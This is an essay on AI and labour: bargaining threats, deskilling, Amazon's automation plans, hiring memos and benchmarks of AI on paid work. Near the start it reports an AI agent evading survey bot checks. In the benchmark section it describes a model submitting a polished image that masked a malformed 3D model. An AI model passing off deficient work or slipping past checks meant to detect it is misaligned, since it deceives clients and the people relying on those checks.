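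Even firms that pay for human opinions could receive AI-generated ones. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, reported in 2025 that an AI agent he had built passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys use to catch careless or automated respondents.

Simulated and ordinary surveys both reduce customers to statistics, but simulated customers also can't bring up problems of their own. A real customer with arthritis may complain that a product's cap is impossible to open, even though nobody asked about it.

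### Customers who pay and workers who obey

The simplest objection to Doctorow's picture is that companies need people to buy things. Colgate-Palmolive can test toothpaste on imaginary shoppers, but it still needs people to buy it. In *Sorry, What*, a blog post about Meta's AI accounts, Carusi makes the same point about small businesses, which gain nothing from bots that like every post but never place an order. Meta's advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend, so an Instagram full of bots would be worthless to them unless humans kept watching. This objection doesn't settle whether people would still have that money if machines took their jobs.

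Zuckerberg has come close to describing the other half of the picture, in which a boss imagines a product and receives it. In May 2025 he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that a business would eventually be able to tell Meta its objective and connect a bank account, without supplying an advertisement or choosing an audience. That could put copywriters and designers out of work, but the plan would still need customers, because it makes commercial sense only if real people see the advertisements and buy something.

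People also regularly replace one another with machines without wishing anyone out of existence. Someone who buys a train ticket on a phone avoids the clerk at the counter, usually because it is quicker, and this is not a sign of solipsism. Executives have much more influence than passengers over who loses a job, and so more responsibility for it, but their choice of a machine is no better evidence of what they believe about other minds.

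One objection is that many owners seem to enjoy having power over people, and without workers they would have no employees to control. A reader who replied to Pluralistic doubted that billionaires want a world without workers, because they seem to love being able to grant or take away the jobs people need.

In his column for The Nerve, Doctorow describes a future that would satisfy such an owner, in which machines do all the work and everyone else lives only as the machines' owners allow. That world still has plenty of other people in it. His examples fit a wish to be rid of other people's ability to refuse better than they fit solipsism. The studio executive wants a script without an argument, and Zuckerberg, on Doctorow's account, wants friends who do as they are told.

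## Critics who see replacement as a way to control workers

Some critics of the AI industry think the threat of replacement matters more than the job losses, because workers who believe they could be dismissed are less able to refuse their employer's demands, even if no one is dismissed. Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, quotes the sociologist Alex Hanna describing AI "as a cudgel against the working class". In Jacobin's *AI Isn't Coming for Our Jobs. It's Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles accepts that the data-centre boom may be creating more jobs than AI destroys, but expects employers to use AI to simplify work and hold down pay. If he is right, AI could harm workers even while employment holds steady.

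### How a threat lowers pay

Suppose a copywriter's work is worth $80,000 a year to an advertising agency, and the writer's next-best job pays $40,000. If they can't agree on a salary, the agency earns nothing from the position and the writer takes the other job. Both do better with any salary between $40,000 and $80,000. If they bargain equally well, they will settle in the middle, at $60,000.

Then a chatbot becomes available that costs $10,000 a year and writes copy worth only $45,000. The agency could make $35,000 by using it, so it will now pay the writer at most $45,000, and the middle of the range falls to $42,500. The chatbot's work is worth little more than half as much as the writer's and the agency never buys it, but its availability lowers the writer's pay by $17,500 a year.

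The writer's salary falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar the agency could make without the writer. The writer loses more if other employers can use the chatbot too, because their offers also fall. If the writer's next-best job now pays $30,000, the agency can settle on a salary of $37,500.

Doctorow (2025), in *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers*, argues that employers can use the people they fire to threaten those who remain, since an unemployed former colleague may accept worse terms.

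Lower pay can also save the job. If the writer earns $60,000, the agency would make more from the chatbot, but at $42,500 it makes more from the writer. *The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 economics paper, includes the same effect in a model of many firms. In the model, a firm that automates a task saves the wage minus the cost of the AI, so the saving shrinks as displaced workers compete for jobs and push wages down. In the extreme case, people keep their jobs but earn little more than the AI would cost.

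The threat of replacement works only if the writer believes it. A writer who knows that the chatbot's copy would drive away the agency's clients can still ask for $60,000. But many workers can't judge how good the software is, and a manager who has just heard a sales presentation may sincerely overrate it. An AI company's promises could therefore lower wages even before its product works.

Employers can also benefit from AI by getting more work out of their staff. Doctorow describes a *New York Times* report from May 2025 that managers at Amazon had raised programmers' targets so far that they could hardly meet them without AI, though the managers had not ordered them to use it. Amazon said AI was there to assist them. Doctorow thinks technology companies used to pamper programmers only because they were scarce, and now want to treat them like warehouse staff. The higher targets are consistent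 with his view, but a company that just wanted more software would raise them too.

### Splitting skilled work

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, explained how an employer can cut the cost of skilled work without a machine, by dividing it into steps and paying less for the easier ones. In a pin factory, the hardest steps needed workers who earned about six shillings a day, while children could do the easiest for a few pence. In 1832 he calculated that pins would cost nearly four times as much if one person made the whole pin, because the employer would have to pay the highest rate for every step.

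The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) that Babbage also wanted control over workers. Lovely quotes Babbage's praise of machinery as a check "against the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents", and says automation still attracts employers not only because it saves money but also because it makes it harder for workers to bargain and organise. But Babbage usually said he wanted to build calculating engines because human calculators made so many errors in mathematical tables, so he may have wanted to prevent inattention for the sake of accuracy rather than control.

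Hagen Blix, a cognitive scientist, and Ingeborg Glimmer apply a similar argument to AI. In a passage from their book reproduced in Working Library's *Why We Fear AI*, they say that companies' efforts to raise productivity are tied to automating supervision and reducing wages, for instance by increasing the number of people who can do a task. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter Blood in the Machine, Blix described AI as an attack on wages from above. Blix has imagined a therapist who watches ten chatbot conversations at once, with five seconds to stop each one from saying something dangerous, but doesn't claim that therapy has reached this point. Such a therapist would still have a job, but the clinic would need much less of their training.

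Acemoglu and colleagues describe two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. The United States has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians, who need special training to become certified and have a median pay of $79,000. One tool would watch through a camera on a hard hat and guide an untrained person so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the repair. The other would suggest tests and procedures to a trained technician and handle the paperwork. An airline might employ the same number of people with either tool, but with the first it could hire almost anyone, and certified mechanics would lose most of their bargaining power.

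The economist Joshua Gans replies that teachers also spread expertise. Reading was once a rare skill that earned people a good living, and mass schooling made it common, yet hardly anyone thinks schooling was bad for workers. The newcomer with the screwdriver gains a job, and passengers may get cheaper flights. This is a good reply to those who object to deskilling only because it lowers experts' pay. But unlike people who learn to read, workers who follow a tool's instructions may have little knowledge of aircraft to take to another employer when the job ends.

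Adam Johnson, a media critic, thinks employers can gain from AI even when it does none of the work. In *"AI" Hype as Pretext for Labor Misclassification*, Johnson considers a studio that gives a writer a chatbot's script and calls the job a rewrite, which pays less than a new script. Johnson says rewriting such a script is simply writing, and compares the trick to Uber's classification of its drivers as independent contractors.

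Whether this is a trick depends on how much work the draft saves. Suppose a new script takes twelve weeks and pays $120,000, while a rewrite pays $40,000. If the chatbot's draft is useless, the writer does twelve weeks' work for a third of the money. If it reduces the work to four weeks, the writer still earns $10,000 a week, but needs three times as many jobs to earn the same total. Johnson was writing about early chatbots, which he thought incapable of serious writing, so the argument is weaker for any draft that saves time. The Hollywood writers' 2023 contract also stops studios from using an AI draft to pay them less.

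### Doctorow's comparison with Taylor

Frederick Winslow Taylor rose to chief engineer at the Midvale steelworks in Philadelphia. According to Truthdig's *AI and the Uncertain Future of Work*, he set strict rules there for repetitive tasks, paid workers by the piece and appointed a "speed boss" to supervise them. His system moved skills from machinists to managers. Once a manager has written down the best way to cut a part, the machinist is easier to replace.

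In his November 2026 essay, Doctorow asks why successful factory owners bought Taylor's system when, in his view, it damaged their businesses. Taylor's men never asked the workers they timed why they worked as they did. They set impossible quotas, and injuries and labour unrest followed. Doctorow answers that factories had become too big for their owners to watch. Any one of thousands of workers might slack off, sabotage the line or start a union, and the owner could not tell who. Taylor offered the owners a workforce that visibly did as it was told. Doctorow thinks AI salesmen appeal to the same fear, as did companies that sold software for monitoring people working from home during the pandemic.

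He is right about the unrest. In 1911 workers at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal went on strike after a Taylor associate tried to time one of them with a stopwatch. But Taylor was not simply a fraud, since he and the metallurgist Maunsel White developed a way of treating steel that let machine tools cut much faster. Taylor also claimed that a labourer at Bethlehem Steel went from loading 12.5 tons of iron a day to 47.5, while his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians doubt parts of this story, but it shows why Taylor's methods appealed to owners, because the labour cost of loading a ton would have fallen from about nine cents to four. Even an owner who cared only about money therefore had good reason to want workers to obey.

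Bethlehem dismissed Taylor in 1901, so at least one employer did not value control enough to keep paying him for it.

### Economists who think firms could choose differently

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson agree with much of this history but explain it differently. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new technology does not automatically make workers richer. English textile mills greatly increased output during the early Industrial Revolution, but ordinary workers' wages barely rose for decades. Pay rose later, as new industries created new kinds of work and workers gained the power to claim a share of the gains. They conclude that societies choose which technologies to develop, and that these choices usually reflect the vision of whoever has power.

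In their 2026 paper with Autor, they trace the drive to automate mainly to incentives and ideology, and they argue that AI is better suited to helping people than replacing them. A machine that works alone has to be nearly flawless, but a tool like a stethoscope is useful if it helps a doctor notice more than before. If they are right, many firms that rush to replace staff will lose money.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers lose economic and political power as machines become better substitutes for them, but keep the power to insist on a share of the gains when machines need their help. He calls this a trap because people who have lost that power may be unable to change course. The name refers to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether they could pass for human in conversation. In 2025, Brynjolfsson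 and colleagues reported from payroll records that employment had fallen for young workers mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks.

The copywriter's case shows why a firm might choose the worse kind of tool. Suppose that instead of the chatbot, the agency could buy software that is useless without a writer but raises the value of the writer's work from $80,000 to $100,000. The writer and the agency would meet halfway between $40,000 and $100,000, so the writer would earn $70,000 and the agency would keep $30,000, minus the price of the software. With the chatbot as a threat, the agency keeps $37,500, so it prefers the chatbot even though the other tool would create $20,000 more value. Profit alone would be reason enough, whether or not the agency enjoys power over the writer.

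Autor and Kausik (2026) take a more optimistic view in *Resolving the automation paradox*, arguing that automation can raise wages while reducing labour's share of national income. For example, 55% of $120 is more than 60% of $100. They estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, and that its fall accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But their proof assumes competitive markets, in which no employer has much power to set pay. It is therefore a better answer to the claim that automation must lower wages than to critics whose complaint is about bargaining.

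### Ordinary reasons to use AI

Most purchases of AI can be explained without a desire to control workers. A manufacturer that can translate its manuals for a tenth of the price will probably do so even if the owner likes the translators. Competition also limits owners' choices. If one translation agency uses AI to cut its price from $100 a page to $40, a rival that keeps charging $100 will lose most of the clients who cannot tell the difference, so its owner might adopt AI despite hating the change.

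Workers also choose these tools for themselves. Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 78% of people who used AI at work were bringing in their own tools. Microsoft sells AI, and some of those people may have felt they had to keep up with colleagues, but employers are unlikely to have imposed tools that workers brought in themselves.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant, like Doctorow, thinks power explains the difference between workers who like AI and those who don't. In *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026), he discusses an analysis of employee reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor. Directors and more senior staff were the most positive about AI, software engineers leaned positive, and insurance claims adjusters were extremely negative. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (Merchant, 2026), posted the next day, he says AI has mostly made workers miserable instead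 of replacing tens of millions of them.

The Glassdoor figures could also reflect AI being better at writing code than at settling insurance claims, so they do not establish Merchant's explanation. Comparing adjusters who chose a tool with adjusters whose managers imposed the same one would be more informative.

### How to separate control from cost

In *But do you use keyboard shortcuts?*, Doctorow (2026) says bosses often want to be reassured that their staff and contractors will use AI, whatever the result. He asks why anyone who wanted good work would care which tool produced it. His evidence is stories people have sent him, so we can't tell from it how common such bosses are. A manager might also insist on AI because employees rarely learn a new tool unless they have to.

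A firm that keeps paying for AI when it saves no money would be better evidence that executives want control, but only after enough time has passed. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their factories around the motors. A firm that loses money on AI for two years may also be making a sensible investment. If it has measured the results for several years, sees no prospect of improvement and still punishes people for not using AI, control becomes a much better explanation, though the executives may just be too embarrassed to admit a mistake.

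Researchers could also compare firms that pay the same wages but whose workers have different amounts of power. If employers adopt AI to cut costs, a unionised office and a non-union office with equal pay and similar work should buy similar tools, but if they adopt it to control workers, the unionised office should automate sooner. Pay must be equal in this comparison because strong unions usually raise wages, which also gives employers a financial reason to automate.

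The bargaining threat should also affect people whose employers never buy the software, like the copywriter. Payroll studies that only count jobs would miss this effect. To detect it, economists would need to find occupations where AI has become a plausible substitute but few employers use it and few people have lost work, then check whether pay has fallen behind the value of what workers produce.

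## What pitches, plans and products show about intentions

Company documents are better evidence of intentions when their writers had something to lose by being wrong. A start-up may win customers by exaggerating on a billboard, but a retailer that plans its warehouses around robots that don't work will be short of staff at Christmas. Investor pitches, advertisements, internal plans and staff memos therefore deserve different amounts of trust, even when companies seem to promise fewer workers in all of them.

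### Morgan Stanley's $13 trillion

The $13 trillion that Doctorow calls the growth story behind AI comes from an August 2025 Morgan Stanley report. The bank's analysts estimated that the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, would gain $920 billion a year, or 41% of what they spend on pay, by fully adopting AI agents and humanoid robots (Lichtenberg, 2025, *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year*). If investors valued that gain at 14 to 17 times its yearly amount, it would add $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the companies' market value.

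According to valley.town's *AI Adoption and the Future of Work* (2025), a set of Korean notes on the report, the analysts used Anthropic's data on requests to Claude to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI agents could do. They multiplied the automated share of a company's work by its number of employees and their median pay. A company with 10,000 employees, median pay of $60,000 and 20% of its work automated would gain $120 million a year, less the cost of the AI.

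The company could get that $120 million by dismissing 2,000 people or by moving them to other work worth as much. The analysts expect some of both. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025) attributes $490 billion of the gain to agents, which may mostly change tasks, and $430 billion to robots, which are more likely to displace people. The bank's economists think AI could raise total employment.

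Doctorow is right that most of the money would come out of payroll. But he describes the figure as part of what AI companies promise their investors, while the bank was estimating gains for the companies that buy AI. Axios' *AI could save firms nearly $1 trillion a year, study finds* (2025) describes the $920 billion as what those buyers would have left after paying to introduce AI. The estimate assumes that they keep the savings. If competition made them pass half on to customers, the increase in market value would fall to between $6.5 trillion and $8 trillion. The bank's analysts warned that full adoption would probably take many years and that some companies might never achieve it.

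Another Morgan Stanley team, Counterpoint Global, looked for the companies that could save the most by automating work. Eaton Vance, an asset manager the bank owns, says the team studied 1,000 companies and found that automating half of their most exposed roles could affect 1.7 million roles and save $207 billion in labour costs. That is about $122,000 a role, roughly twice typical full-time pay in the United States. The figure fits Doctorow's view that investors are mainly interested in well-paid workers.

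Neither estimate can show that an executive wants to replace workers, because the analysts who made them do not run the companies. The estimates help to sell shares, but executives can also learn from them what shareholders hope to see.

### Investors who count wages

Venture capitalists, who fund start-ups in return for shares, have linked AI's market to wages more directly. They judge a start-up partly by its addressable market, the total yearly spending it could compete for. In 2024 Foundation Capital put the market for AI at $4.6 trillion by counting salaries and outsourced services as well as software. Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital wrote that October that AI companies turn labour into software, so they compete for the trillions of dollars spent on services. Mechanize's founders went furthest, counting all the world's wages to reach their $60 trillion.

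The call centre with 100 employees shows the attraction. A software company charging it $50 a month per employee would earn $60,000 a year. The payroll is $5 million, about 83 times as much.

A start-up can count wages in its potential market without planning to replace the people who earn them. A tool that lets each worker take 25% more calls, for example, is worth about $1 million a year to a busy call centre that keeps all its staff, so the seller could charge far more than $60,000 for it.

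How a company charges is better evidence of its intentions. Huang and Grady's example was Sierra, a customer-service company that Sequoia has invested in. Sierra charges for each problem its AI agent resolves, so replacing call-centre work is a way for it to make money, whatever its founders feel about the people who do that work now.

### "Stop hiring humans"

In October 2024 Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, began putting up billboards that read "Stop hiring humans". IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* reports that the campaign reached Times Square and bus stops across Manhattan, and that another slogan was "Artisans Won't Come into Work Hungover". Artisan sells an AI sales agent called Ava, which finds potential customers and emails them. According to Government Technology's *Who is behind the 'Stop Hiring Humans' billboards in San Francisco?*, the company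 said Ava needed "no human input" and cost 96% less than a person in the same role.

Critics of AI often mention these billboards, and Jacobin's introduction to its interview with Doctorow lists them with AI layoffs and lying chatbots. But Artisan's founder, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, said in 2024 that he had simply wanted something that would "draw eyes". According to Futurism, he also told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that he didn't think people should stop hiring humans and that Artisan was hiring a lot of them.

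Carmichael-Jack (2026), in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, says the campaign cost $2 million and brought in millions of dollars in annual revenue. He says the slogan referred to a category of work, sending hundreds of nearly identical emails to strangers, and that people should still make the phone calls. In August 2026 he retired the slogan and started recruiting Artisan's first human business development representative, the kind of junior salesperson whose emailing Ava does.

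When a vendor hires a person for the job its product supposedly does, that suggests its claims about the product are a sales pitch. Artisan has now done this, but it was the company's first such hire, so it had apparently followed its own advice for that job until 2026.

The essay has a commercial purpose. Carmichael-Jack says every customer he has watched had more people in sales and marketing after a year, but he gives no figures. Artisan also chose to compare Ava's cost with a person's, which is most useful to a manager deciding whether to employ that person.

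The slogan about hangovers is the closest match to Doctorow's world without people. It is aimed at managers who are tired of employees behaving like human beings, and has nothing to do with price. It is unclear whether the slogan persuaded any managers, because some of the attention the billboards got came from angry people.

### Amazon's plans

Amazon's internal documents, which the *New York Times* reported on in October 2025, deserve more weight than a billboard. RetailWire's *What Repercussions Will Result From Amazon’s Automation Push?* quotes a passage saying that in 2024 executives told Amazon's board they hoped robots would let the company avoid adding to its US workforce, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Amazon would otherwise need more than 600,000 extra people.

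Amazon would save about 30 cents an item, and heise online's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots* gives a total of $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. By 2027 the company expected to need 160,000 fewer people than it otherwise would. If that number builds up evenly over the three years, Amazon avoids paying for about 240,000 years of work and saves about $52,500 for each. Its average warehouse pay is a little over $23 an hour, or about $48,000 a year before benefits. The savings are therefore about what one would expect if they came mostly from wages, which makes replacing workers a way to cut costs.

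Karen Weise, who wrote the report, also discussed control in an interview, WFAE's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025). The host pointed out that people have accidents and need medical insurance, and Weise agreed that standardised work is more predictable and more in the company's control. That was Weise's interpretation, but a company can want predictable costs without disliking its workers.

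Amazon replied that the documents gave only one group's view, but Weise said that some of them were presentations to the board. Even if the board didn't adopt the plans, this weakens Amazon's reply, because the team was taking them to the company's leadership.

The strongest hint of a declared goal concerns Jeff Bezos. In *Letter to Bezos* (2025), Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon, cites the *Times* as reporting that Bezos pushed staff to imagine what fully automating the company's operations would take. That request does not show that Bezos decided to do it.

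The published documents do not say whether Amazon would dismiss anyone, and it might not need to. The *Times* reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly staff was about 150% a year. The company could therefore shrink a warehouse's workforce quickly by not replacing people who quit, and the applicants it would otherwise have hired would not know that robots were the reason.

Amazon also foresaw that this would hurt some towns. According to a passage of the *Times* report quoted by Prosper Show, a trade conference for Amazon sellers, the company considered presenting itself as a "good corporate citizen" by taking part in parades and a toy charity. Someone who saw job losses as an unwanted side effect might be expected to plan retraining or new work, while parades would protect Amazon's reputation without providing jobs.

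The documents don't support the other half of Doctorow's charge, about customers. Amazon's executives hoped to use fewer workers per parcel, but their plan depended on people buying twice as much.

### Hiring memos

In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told his staff in a memo that AI use was now a basic expectation. Before asking for more people, he wrote, "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI", according to Fortune (2025). He published the memo in April because it was leaking anyway, as Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO* explains. The memo also made AI use part of performance reviews and applied the rules to executives.

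Lütke asked whether AI could do the work, not which option would be cheaper. Suppose a team could hire someone who costs $100,000 and brings in $150,000, or use an AI system that costs $20,000 and brings in $40,000. The employee would add $50,000 to profit and the AI only $20,000. But a manager who took the rule literally would have to admit that AI can do the work, though badly, and might lose the chance to hire the more profitable employee. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* makes a related objection, that a team can't prove a negative.

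This could be a sign of the preference for AI over people that critics suspect. But Lütke gave a different reason, that Shopify had to stay ahead so that its merchants could succeed. He also gave staff a wide choice of tools and asked them to share what they learned, according to Workplace Journal's *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as baseline expectation* (2025). A strict rule may be the only way to get busy managers to try the tools. The memo is better evidence of how Shopify would grow than of whether it wanted a smaller staff.

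Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, sent a similar memo a month later. He said teams could add staff only if they could not automate more of their work, and that Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could handle. After a public backlash, he said he did not see AI replacing his employees and that the company was hiring as fast as before. The plan for contractors is much stronger evidence of an intention to replace workers than the hiring rule is, because it covers work that Duolingo was already paying people to do.

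Few of the people who lose out under rules like these are easy to identify. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic's customers are not typical of all employers, but one would expect this pattern if many of them applied Lütke's rule, whether or not they wrote it down.

### What start-ups build and what workers want

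*Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford study by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), compares AI products with workers' wishes. It asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. After considering how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job, the workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the task completely. Fifty-two AI experts rated how well current systems could do the same tasks.

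For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, which the researchers counted as wanting automation. Only 7.1% of the tasks drew strong enthusiasm, with an average of 4 or more. In the arts, design and media, workers wanted automation for only 17.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. On a separate question, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often wanted an equal partnership with AI.

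The researchers then took 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor that funds and trains very young start-ups, and had a language model match them to tasks. Tasks that workers did not much want automated made up about 44% of all tasks and received 41.0% of the matches, slightly less than if the start-ups had picked tasks at random. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference in the average number of companies per task between tasks workers wanted automated and those they did not.

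The findings suggest that start-ups pay little attention to what workers want. Most of the matched tasks were in software and business analysis, where start-ups know the work and customers have money. This pattern best fits the side-effect sense of "aim", since it shows neither a wish to replace people nor much effort to avoid replacing them.

The study also can't show which products replace people. It used the language model to classify whether the workers who do a task were the intended users of a company's product. A call-centre tool would count because the workers use it, but an agent that answered every call by itself might not, because the workers would be gone and their manager would be the customer. The matching may therefore leave out some of the companies that matter most to the dispute.

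The averages are also uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and income, the task being rated explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings. They got a similar split when they repeated the analysis with 238 tasks that had clearer ratings. They collected the answers between January and May 2025, before workers had seen what later agents could do. They also left out physical work, so the study offers no evidence about warehouses.

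### Hiring by AI companies

People who doubt that AI companies aim to replace workers can point to the companies' hiring. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), even though AI agents do much of its work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents Anthropic's employees were directing worked six hours for every hour the employees worked.

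The same research found that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares, so the number of juniors may still have grown. If a department of 100 people with 21 juniors tripled in size, a 14% share would give it 42 juniors. But in an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

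Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. That fits a business that hires whoever is most useful better than one that wants no staff.

These figures come from a company with a product to sell. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted by the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, shortly before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public. The finding that agents do six times as many hours of work as employees helps to promote agents. The fall in junior hiring is harder to dismiss as advertising, because it gives critics evidence.

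Anthropic's rapid hiring shows that it can't yet run itself with AI alone, which counts against any sales pitch for complete replacement now, but we can't infer from it what the company wants in the long run. The makers of combine harvesters hired thousands of factory workers while their machines reduced the number of people on farms.

### Assistants and how people use them

AI companies also sell many of their products as assistants, such as Microsoft's Copilot, but these names are weak evidence of what the companies intend. Huang and Grady described start-ups that begin by selling a copilot, which a person supervises, and use the experience to earn the chance to sell an autopilot, which works alone. An assistant may therefore be a stage on the way to replacement, even if its sellers describe it accurately today.

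In *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, Fox and Shorey (2025) accuse Amazon of using the language of collaboration to disguise automation. They say the company deliberately sought to avoid terms such as "automation", though its staff had only discussed doing so. Still, marketing can either hide or exaggerate the replacement of workers. Amazon's staff considered presenting robots as colleagues of the people they would replace, while Artisan advertised a tool for sales teams as a replacement for them.

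Data on how people use AI tools avoid the problem of marketing language. Anthropic classifies a conversation with Claude as automation when the user hands over a task, and as augmentation when the user works through it with Claude or learns from it. In November 2025, 52% of conversations were augmentation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. In August 2025, automation had been slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%. Automation is much more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, making up 77% of that use in Anthropic's September 2025 report.

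Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to write the code.

These figures don't measure whether anyone lost work. If a manager spends an afternoon designing a brochure with Claude instead of paying a designer, Anthropic would probably class the conversation as augmentation because the manager worked closely with Claude, but the designer has lost work. When a translator hands Claude a dull invoice and spends the time on a novel instead, the conversation would count as automation, but the translator might be better off. And if one person used to decide what a team built and four others wrote the code, Claude Code could take over most of the four programmers' decisions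 while the data still showed a human in charge.

Surveys of users are limited evidence. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June 2026 report, and about half thought AI could already handle at least half of their tasks. But according to *Snippets from the Anthropic Economic Index June 2026 report*, three in ten of those who expected AI to handle most or nearly all of their work within a year had computing or mathematical jobs, so the sample does not represent workers in general.

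Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) warns that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. The company also has an interest in reassuring people who fear for their jobs, so it could gain from either a high or a low automation figure. Anthropic uses its data to show that people collaborate with Claude, while Morgan Stanley's analysts used the same data to estimate how much companies could save on pay.

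### How much each kind of evidence proves

Amazon's documents are the strongest evidence here, because they link savings to jobs the company would not have to fill, and executives told the board they hoped to avoid that hiring. The billboards are quoted most often but are the weakest evidence.

| Evidence | Sense of "aim" it fits best | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
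| Morgan Stanley's estimate and wage-based market sizes | Sales story | Investors expect much of AI's value to come out of pay | That an executive wants fewer staff, or that AI can deliver the savings |
| Charging for each problem AI resolves | Business means | The seller earns more as people do less of the work | That the seller wants those people out of a job |
| Artisan's billboards | Sales story | Its founder thought insulting human workers would attract attention | That he meant it, or that buyers agreed |
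| Amazon's documents | Business means | Senior staff treated avoided hiring as a gain | That Amazon will carry out the plan, or wants no workers at all |
| Hiring memos | Business means | Executives want managers to consider AI before people | Whether they want a smaller company or faster learning |
| The Stanford study | Side effect | Start-ups in early 2025 paid little attention to workers' wishes | Which products replace their users |
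| Hiring by AI companies | None; it counts against promises of complete replacement now | Their products can't yet run a company | What they will do when the products improve |
| Assistant products and usage data | None clearly | How people use the tools today | What the makers intend, or who lost work as a result |

None of these sources shows an executive rejecting a more profitable option because it involved employing people. Lütke's rule could lead to such a decision, but only if Shopify's managers applied it literally and he backed them after seeing the cost.

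## Whether AI can do the jobs, and what employers have done

Doctorow says AI systems cannot do the jobs that salesmen offer to automate, while Mechanize's founders expect machines to do all of them eventually. For years neither side had a good measurement, because researchers mostly tested AI on exam questions and coding exercises, and a model can pass a bar exam without being able to handle a client. Since 2025 several groups have tested AI systems on work that people had been paid to do.

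### Tests on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* is the benchmark closest to ordinary paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work for it, mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each sample includes the brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. The researchers kept 240 projects, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement. Half had taken a professional at least 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633.

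An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must return a finished product. Three people compare this product with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists amateurish drawings, videos that stopped early and a house whose design changed from one view to the next among the most common failures. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November Anthropic measured 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 99 projects. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) gives 17.9% for the previous version, released two months earlier. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives about 21% for both Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,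 so Fable 5.2 is far ahead of the other systems.

A client who uses an agent also pays for its failed attempts, so an agent that passes 41% of projects does not cut the client's costs by 41%. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had cost that much, each completed project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At the same cost per attempt, a 41.3% success rate would lower this to about $363. The client would also have to check which attempts had succeeded.

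Judging AI's work is harder than it sounds. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, although its 3D model was malformed. The center, which helped to build the index, also tested an AI agent as a judge. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%. An employer who relies on AI to check AI could also accept bad work.

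OpenAI's own test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers more ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, which span 44 occupations. Experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in about 48% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

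A variant of the test ranks newer models against one another. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 points on it, over 100 more than Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, but these ratings do not measure how often either model would match a professional.

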